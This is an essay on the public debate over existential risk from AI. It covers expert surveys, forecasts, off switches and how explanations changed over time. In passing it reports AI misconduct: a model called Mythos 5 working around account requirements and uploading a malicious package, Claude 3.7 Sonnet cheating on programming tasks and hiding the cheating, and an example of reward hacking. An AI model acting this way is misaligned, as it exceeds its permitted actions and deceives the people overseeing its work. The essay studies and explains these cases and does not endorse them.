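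Events have confirmed the modest part of this answer. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The attack shows what software can do without a body, but because people were behind it, it doesn't show what software would do by itself. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence of that, and it also shows how lacking a body can hinder a model. The model needed an email address to register with PyPI, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried to get money to buy one, failed, and then found a free email provider that didn't require a number.

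Causing human extinction would be much harder than causing harm. An AI runs on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people do most of that work. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop running unless robots could take over. Urban avoided this problem by giving Turry microscopic machines that could build anything it needed. Software's lack of a body is therefore a weak reason to expect no harm, but a stronger reason to doubt that an AI could do without people any time soon.

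### The cost of pulling the plug

Companies can still withdraw the AI systems they run. The leading models run in data centres, and a developer can in effect switch its model off by no longer accepting requests to it. Developers routinely retire old models this way.

Switching off a model is harder when people depend on it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and users complained so much that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Those users had a newer model to switch to, but businesses that have built their products or daily work around AI would lose much more if nothing replaced it. A company that withdrew its best model while its rivals kept theirs would mostly be sending them its customers. It could switch the model off in a moment, just as an engineer could cut off a city's electricity, but it would take an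 extraordinary emergency for anyone to give the order.

Schmidt sounded less relaxed by December 2024. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports his view that people should seriously think about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. "In theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug," he said, and he wanted to be sure the AI could not interfere.

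No single person could switch off every AI system. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy that the developer cannot recall. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a shared off switch that would let governments halt dangerous AI work in many places at once. It lists unanswered questions, including who should control the switch, when they should press it, and how widely AI can spread before such a switch stops being feasible.

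## Was the danger too distant, and were the experts unworried?

How soon governments need a shared off switch depends on how soon dangerous AI could arrive. Many readers in 2014 and 2015 thought it was very far off. The people warning them were a physicist, a philosopher and some rich businessmen, so it was natural to ask what the people who built AI thought.

### Famous people outside their field

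Ramez Naam, a writer who had once worked at Microsoft, said in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that, as far as he knew, none of Musk, Hawking or Gates had done substantial work on AI. He quoted researchers who were calmer, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the popular fear came from confusing intelligence with autonomy.

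Galanos (2019) made an academic version of the complaint in *Exploring expanding expertise*, which followed the public warnings from 2014 to 2018. Galanos called people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they carried their authority from one field into another. Their statements influenced policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, while experts on AI were largely absent from the debate.

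It is sensible to ask who is making an argument you cannot check yourself, and knowing about black holes does not help anyone predict software. But Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, was one of Hawking's co-authors on the Independent op-ed, so some of the experts who seemed to be absent had only been left out of the headlines. A later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, also covers an insider, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who became a prominent commentator on existential risk.

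### Overpopulation on Mars

Sceptical articles often quoted Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

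Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on more Chinese and English text than anyone could read in a lifetime, by a wide margin, and they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He may well have been right, but an important new idea arrived quickly. In 2017, researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

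Ng's comparison with Mars also assumes, without showing it, that the danger from AI would develop slowly and visibly. Overpopulation on Mars would take generations, and people could respond once housing became scarce. The danger from AI might appear with much less warning, which is why Bostrom wanted safety work to begin early.

Ng was less dismissive of safety research than his joke suggests. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that by December he had changed the location in his overpopulation joke to Alpha Centauri, but said that someone should be doing long-term safety research, even if it didn't appeal to him. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, replied that anyone so uncertain could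 not rule out human-level AI in twenty years. That reply also counts against Ng's own guess of hundreds of years. In March 2016 Ng told an audience that he did not object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it", according to Fortune (2016).

### Alexander's list

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He recalled that people used to tell him to come back when anyone besides internet cranks believed in the danger. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates did, people told him that real experts disagreed.

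Alexander listed ten living researchers who had taken the subject seriously in public. They included Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the leading textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Alan Turing and Irving Good, since Turing had written that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

The list shows that respectable people in the field shared the worry, but not how many. Alexander, who had accused Naam of choosing only sceptics, chose only people who fitted his own case. He also counted researchers who expected a singularity soon, whether or not they feared it. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

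Alexander had a better argument, that the two sides hardly disagreed. Yann LeCun of Facebook, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified working on them in advance. On the other side, two advocates of safety research wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. Alexander concluded that the real dispute was about when to start preparing.

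Some of Alexander's readers were not satisfied. Harald K compared worried AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, because people optimistic about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander answered that anyone who calls AI researchers biased and everybody else ignorant has nobody left to trust. Steve Johnson pointed out that both groups could be untrustworthy, each for its own reason. That is logically correct, but it leaves readers no choice but to judge the arguments themselves.

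### A tiny chance of a huge disaster

Evans did not claim that the danger was impossible. He thought the case for working on it resembled a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal does not believe him, so the stranger keeps promising more. Suppose the wallet holds £20 and Pascal sees one chance in ten billion that the stranger will pay. A promise of a trillion pounds is then worth £100 on average, and by that arithmetic Pascal should hand over the wallet. Evans thought people justified spending on AI safety the same way, by multiplying a tiny probability by billions of imaginary future lives.

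He also suspected the motives of those who made the argument, because it flattered them to be among the few who might save mankind and the argument brought their organisations donations. Financial motives are a poor guide to who is right here, though, because the companies building AI had far more money at stake than the charities did.

The first comment under Alexander's post made the same comparison with Pascal's mugging. A reader called Planet replied that the puzzle arises only when the probability is tiny, and that many AI researchers did not think the probability here was. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 400 million of the eight billion people now alive, even without counting future generations. Evans had a stronger point when he mentioned the small chance of *preventing* a disaster. A danger can be large even if any particular project does almost nothing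 to reduce it, and in 2015 no safety organisation could show how much difference its work would make.

### One poll, two conclusions

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 answers as percentages, which are converted to numbers of people below.

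| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the experts thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

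Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. That figure combines the 54 people who chose "more than 25 years" with the six who expected it sooner. Both totals are correct, and both include the same 54 people. Russell, who was one of them, was surprised to find himself counted among those who saw no threat.

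Etzioni had not asked his respondents whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked about danger in his own survey, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni's longest option also covered both 26 years and 500 years, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to start work now.

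In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but defended the use of data.

The fellows have been right so far. When the ten years ended in March 2026, no machine was much better than the best people in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills.

### What larger surveys found

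*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median expert put an even chance on human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90 per cent chance on it by 2075. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts then led surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers published at leading venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which used a definition that was somewhat easier to meet.

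| Year of survey | Even chance of human-level AI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

In 2014 shivohum complained on MetaFilter that experts were always promising human-level AI in twenty years. If that were still happening, the number of years in the last column would stay about the same. Instead it fell, especially in the year after ChatGPT's release.

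The dates are not very reliable. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave an even chance of automating all *tasks* by 2047 but all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Researchers asked to name a year for human-level AI also gave dates about half as far away as those asked for probabilities for fixed years.

The answers about extinction have similar problems. The median researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When a different group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher. Still, on every version of the question, more than a third of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more.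 The median in the 2019 survey was only 2 per cent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way Grace and colleagues framed the question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In summer 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

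These findings do not contradict each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent thinks survival far more likely, and may reasonably spend more time worrying about fraud and propaganda. Many voters who think extinction likely also put other issues first. We also know little about the researchers who did not respond, since 15 per cent of those invited answered Grace's survey and under 8 per cent answered O'Donovan's.

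### Experts who went public

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. LeCun had cited Bengio in the earlier debate for the view that there was still plenty of time.

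The statement ended the argument that only outsiders were worried, but experts still disagreed about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who puts it at practically zero.

In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some of them work with systems the public has not seen, so their concern is worth noticing. But someone can want a way to slow AI down without expecting a disaster, and we can't tell from the number of signatures what most employees think.

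The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further that September. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term".

Opinion among researchers may have moved in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to measure any change.

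### Those who remain unpersuaded

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known recent case against the idea of imminent superintelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades. A new method can appear suddenly, but hospitals, courts and factories need years to build products around it, test them and reorganise their work. They think people can stay in control during that time. O'Donovan and colleagues think the everyday worries in their survey fit this view. They also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

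In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five experts answered the title question. One of them, the ethicist Simon Coghlan, said no because he saw little evidence that a superintelligence able to devastate the world was coming any time soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory, so a new record on a test does not necessarily refute it. The argument is less reassuring about systems that act by themselves. Claude Mythos 5 did not need a hospital or a court to adopt it before it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

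### How the forecasts have done

Legg made one of the boldest predictions in Alexander's post. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened", and things to "get really crazy" some time between 2025 and 2040. In November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By his own account, his mid-2020s date was probably a few years too early. Romano's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* reported that Etzioni expected AI to fall short of human intelligence even in 2035.

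Mathematics is a clearer test. In late 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. For famous unsolved problems, such as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, they expected 27 years. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, three years after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers had expected AI to be able to wire a new house before it could produce either kind of proof, but electricians still do that work.

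Experts have also underestimated AI's progress in programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that results on a test of hard programming problems had outpaced the median expert's forecast. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

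The experts in that survey nevertheless expected AGI much later than Legg did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general.

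Neither side has been clearly better at predicting recent AI progress, so their track records don't show which one to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

Readers who thought in 2014 that superintelligence was not close were right, and Bostrom had said the same. Those who relied on Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" now have much less support for their view. Even the cautious panel's date of 2050 is within the expected lifetime of most people alive today.

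### Would it happen suddenly?

A reader could expect human-level AI by 2040 and still reject Urban's story of a leap far beyond it within hours. Most researchers doubt that such a leap would happen very quickly. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Respondents were more evenly divided on the argument for a slower explosion, in which AI takes over research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016.

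So far, progress has looked more like what Hanson expected than what Urban described. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is very fast for a technology, but the public could watch it happen over years.

This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. Bostrom's explosion begins when machines do most of the research, and people did most of it during nearly all of those years. Public releases also leave out the systems that companies choose not to release. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced programming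 or research skills for internal use.

Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Yet sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power, since an AI that produces many ideas quickly still needs chips to test them. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying they had watched earlier objections fail, while sceptics pointed out that companies gain from impressing investors. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than most.

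In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of Google DeepMind's code changes.

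The two reports are compatible because one is about a share of the work and the other is about speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI instantly finishes 26 days' worth of the work. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
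|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The real gain at Anthropic was presumably smaller than 1.35 times, because Claude's work takes time and people supervised it. The 26 per cent figure is also only a rough estimate, because Anthropic used ratings from its own models to reach it. AI could easily lead a quarter of a company's research without clearly changing its rate of progress. DeepMind's position may also have shifted since October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

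The table also shows that raising AI's share of the work from 0 to 50 per cent at most doubles the speed, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent can multiply the speed by ten. A steady increase could therefore make little difference for years and a very large one near the end, without any sudden breakthrough. But the last few per cent may be the hardest to hand over to AI, and if they consist of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, more intelligent software will not remove the wait.

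## How did the objections change the way AI risk is explained?

By the summer of 2015, people who took the danger from AI seriously were spending a lot of time explaining what they did not believe. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, published a list of ten myths about AI risk that year, after news articles quoted him misleadingly.

Armstrong said it was a myth that he and his colleagues were certain AI would doom humanity; they only thought the probability was too high to ignore. He denied that the argument assumed a machine too stupid to understand its instructions, the assumption From Bklyn had found silly about Turry. He also objected to people who treated uncertainty as a reason to relax, because saying that AI will take countless decades, or will certainly be safe, is a very specific prediction.

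Lay readers had raised several of these points, but it was journalists who provoked Armstrong into writing the list. He posted it on a forum where few lay readers would see it, and one commenter asked why he was correcting news articles for people who already understood the mistakes.

Muehlhauser also had specialists in mind when he started his list of replies that August. He included a reply only if it dealt in detail with a particular critic, and he left out an essay by Scott Alexander because it answered what people in general say. In the current list, "timelines" is a topic of seven replies, "malevolence confusion" of six and "consciousness confusion" of three. In February 2016 a reader, Tom Ellis, suggested that the list would be more helpful if it were arranged by argument instead of by author. Later explanations were mostly arranged by argument, though there is no sign that anyone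 was following his advice.

The best-known list for the general public is part of the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It corrects both enthusiasts and sceptics. According to the institute, we do not know whether superhuman AI will arrive this century. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The institute also compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

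The other side also used the word "myth". *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths* (2016), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, treated the fear itself as the myth. ITIF worried that such myths would slow AI down and so harm economic growth.

### Competence instead of malice

In October 2015 someone who taught AI told Hawking on Reddit about an argument that came up in every course, "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher would tell students that the media exaggerated the danger, and that the real risk was that AI, like any complicated program nobody fully understands, would behave unpredictably in unusual cases. The software had no motives, the teacher said, and was only optimising a function that people had written, though ruthlessly. Students who had read about Hawking's warnings disagreed, and the teacher asked Hawking whether the two views were compatible.

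Tegmark reprinted Hawking's reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking explained that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if its goals differed from theirs. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill, drowning the ants even though the teacher had nothing against them.

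This is the clearest case of an objection leading to an explanation, because both the question and the answer are on record. In his BBC interview ten months earlier, Hawking had talked about machines redesigning themselves, but the teacher's question led him to talk about goals. Bostrom had already described an AI without malice, the paperclip maximizer, but Hawking put the idea in a form short enough to repeat. The Future of Life Institute tells the anthill story in almost the same words on an undated page. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, so either could have borrowed from the other.

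Hawking began his reply with "You're right" but then described a different danger from the teacher's. The teacher was concerned about unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, which becomes rarer as engineers make software more reliable. Hawking described a machine that reliably pursues the wrong goal, and improving such a machine makes it more dangerous.

Some other answers in the same session show how standard the replies had become. Hawking gave the same account of instrumental convergence, word for word, to the biologist who doubted that a machine would want to reproduce and to another person who asked about the will to survive. A recent graduate in AI asked whether he was warning about current systems or the distant future. Hawking said he meant the distant future, and advised against trusting anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would come in the graduate's lifetime.

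### Terminator pictures

The people who gave the warnings had used films themselves, as when Hawking and his co-authors opened their op-ed in The Independent with *Transcendence*. But by 2015 many researchers were tired of seeing their field illustrated with armed robots. The Future of Life Institute called such articles "rather impressive" for combining three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots, in a scenario that AI researchers do not worry about.

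Kambhampati (2015), in *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, told an international AI conference that researchers were mostly reacting to the coverage when they should have been framing it. Much of the public debate, he said, was about "stopping evil AI". His title echoes *Don't Think of an Elephant!*, a book by the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that denying an idea makes people think of it. The lists of myths had this problem, since Armstrong reminded readers of Terminators by telling them to forget about Terminators.

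The complaints continued, but for different reasons. In the BBC's *Why Terminator*, written around the release of a new Terminator film, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson said that the press treats AI like something dug out of the ground or found on Mars. She wanted journalists to show the cubicles of the people who develop it. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* makes a complaint unrelated to superintelligence, that the robots in the pictures are often white and sometimes have breasts.

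AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) found that, despite the objections, academic publications as well as the media still illustrated articles about autonomous weapons with red-eyed humanoids. Some outlets print these pictures but explain in the caption that killer robots do not look like this. Journalists are not the only ones responsible, because campaigners against such weapons also borrow from science fiction to get people's attention. Researchers' annoyance with the press seems to have driven the campaign against these pictures more than anything lay readers said did.

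### From paperclips to a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which hardly mentioned superintelligence. The paper described five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using a robot that cleans an office as its main example.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
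| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Limited supervision | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use methods on a factory floor that were safe only in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offers good evidence that criticism changed the presentation, because Amodei and his colleagues wrote that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and cited critics who had made that complaint. However, they cited published critics, not people in comment threads.

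Others also used everyday examples, such as the cauldron in Soares's 2017 talk, which the Future of Life Institute published on its website. By then there was also a real example, an OpenAI boat-racing program that drove its boat in circles. Engineers could watch it do this even if they doubted that anyone would ever build a paperclip maximizer.

The new explanations leave out how AI could cause human extinction. A reader can accept everything in the table and conclude that robots need better testing, which the teacher on Reddit already thought. Arguing from a broken vase to extinction still requires the claims that sceptics rejected, about how capable machines could become and whether people could stop them.

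### Questions and answers

Alexander wrote his *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016, loosely adapting the explanations from Bostrom's book but arranging them as a conversation with a sceptic. The sceptic says that it all sounds like science fiction and that AIs are not yet as smart as rats. When Alexander compares humanity's position to that of lions, which are stronger than people but live at our mercy, the sceptic replies that lions would tear a single unarmed human to shreds. Alexander answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with, and the sceptic asks what that means. Readers can go straight to their own objection, and if the answer doesn't satisfy them, they may find their next objection below it.

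One of the better answers is Alexander's reply to Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. If 100 colonists doubled their number every twenty years on a planet with room for 10 billion, Mars would be three quarters full after about 523 years and completely full about eight years later, so colonists who waited until it looked crowded would have only about eight years left. (Alexander's own figures, 458 and 464 years, are too low, but this does not affect his point.)

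Alexander also asks whether the case for an intelligence explosion just extrapolates an exponential curve too far, which is close to Sing Or Swim's complaint about Urban's graph. He replies that such curves sometimes do continue: the world economy took a thousand years to double after AD 1, and now takes about ten. But his own example is open to the same complaint. He imagines an AI that makes its first breakthrough in nine days and becomes about 10 per cent faster with each one. If each wait is a tenth shorter than the last, the total never exceeds 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 days, however many breakthroughs there are. The AI would therefore make infinitely many breakthroughs within 90 days unless physical limits stopped it first, as Alexander says they would.

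That result depends on each breakthrough increasing the AI's speed by the same percentage. If the first made it 10 per cent faster, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the AI would never become more than about 21 per cent faster than at the start. Alexander gives no evidence for the constant 10 per cent, and Sing Or Swim could fairly have called this graph made up as well.

Alexander's answer in the FAQ is out of date because the objection has become weaker. In 2016 he conceded that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test, but an editor has since added a note that GPT-4 outscored 89 per cent of people on university and law exams.

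Alexander wrote the sceptic's lines himself, so the FAQ is only indirect evidence of what readers asked. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, worked from questions people had actually asked him. In 2017 he began a video series called "Why Not Just", about suggestions that viewers kept making, such as bringing up an AI like a child. His team later built an interactive FAQ. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* (2023), one of a series of monthly threads, invited people to ask anything they had felt too embarrassed to ask, and said that the questions and answers would go into Miles's FAQ. Readers clearly helped shape the explanation here, although people who visit such a thread are already more curious than most.

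Stuart Russell gave the objections a whole chapter, "The Not-So-Great Debate", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Alexander's review of the book, *Book Review*, quotes several of Russell's replies. Russell replies to Ng that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Another section of the chapter discusses switching the machine off, putting it in a box and merging with it.

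Alexander thought the great achievement of Russell's book was making the danger "not sound weird", and could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along. Russell begins with problems people have already heard of, such as biased algorithms and social media. He explains them as cases of machines pursuing what we told them to pursue instead of what we wanted, and only then moves on to superintelligence. He imagines a household robot called Robbie, which shops and books appointments for a woman called Harriet.

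Russell also claims less than Bostrom. He does not assume a sudden leap in intelligence or swarms of microscopic machines, so readers who found those parts absurd have less to reject. But Alexander thought some of the present-day problems Russell started from were exaggerated. Fake videos, for example, had been around for a couple of years without the political disasters that newspapers had predicted. If those alarms turn out to be false, readers may trust the larger warning less because Russell presented it alongside them.

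### From "we don't" to a halt

In 2015 Armstrong's list of myths included the claim that people worried about AI wanted to stop AI research. He wrote "We don't", and argued that existing research was very far from anything dangerous and that the researchers who understood the risk were the most likely to make AI safe. The Future of Life Institute likewise said that the best approach was "not to impede" the technology but to speed up the wisdom needed to manage it. As late as 2019, Russell ended his chapter on the debate with a passage from Alexander's 2015 post, in which both sides agree that "we shouldn't panic or start trying to ban AI research".

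In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that if anyone built too powerful an AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die. Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI published a draft treaty to go with it.

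Armstrong had also called it a myth that the people giving the warning are certain of doom, and the title makes that belief harder to dismiss. Muehlhauser's corrections to Urban had already shown that Armstrong did not speak for everyone on this point.

When Armstrong made his denial, one reader replied that he did want to stop all AI research. Another had considered whether to slow it down, but decided that an ineffective attempt would only antagonise researchers and create a public relations problem. A third thought a slowdown might make sense once people expected AI very soon. So at least one of them had partly tactical reasons for not asking for a slowdown, and others may have kept quiet for fear of looking like enemies of technology.

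There is no good evidence that lay readers' objections caused the later change. Armstrong had said that research was far from the dangerous areas, but this reason became weaker as AI improved. In his essay, Yudkowsky was reacting to the companies, complaining that OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve the alignment problem and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

People who want a halt to AI development now have to explain what they mean by one. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that an "off-switch" would not mean shutting down all AI development, and admitted that "branding is hard." He wanted governments to have the technical and legal means to agree on strict limits, and to check that others were keeping to them, if they ever decided to.

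### The old objections in 2025

MIRI's communications staff put together a large set of online answers to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MIRI does not expect anyone to read them from beginning to end. Readers can look up an objection and send in a question if they don't find theirs.

The reply to the oldest objection has almost reversed. The Future of Life Institute had asked readers to imagine telling an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arriving "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The car was dangerous because it did exactly what its passenger said. MIRI's *Aren't AIs just tools?* answers that AIs are "grown, not crafted" and already do things nobody told them to. One example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating by putting ready-made answers in other files.

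Both replies can be true, since a system might take one instruction too literally and ignore another. Better wording might have helped the passenger, but it would not have stopped Claude from learning to cheat in training. Deep learning made the new reply possible by providing examples, of which there were few in 2014.

A harder question is why training a machine to want something would not make it want that thing. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward* returns to the comparison between training and natural selection. MIRI asked people in an online poll whether they would pay a mysterious being one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into a million children they would never meet. Someone who cared above all about spreading their genes would pay at once. Anyone who hesitates can see that wanting children is different from wanting to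 spread their genes.

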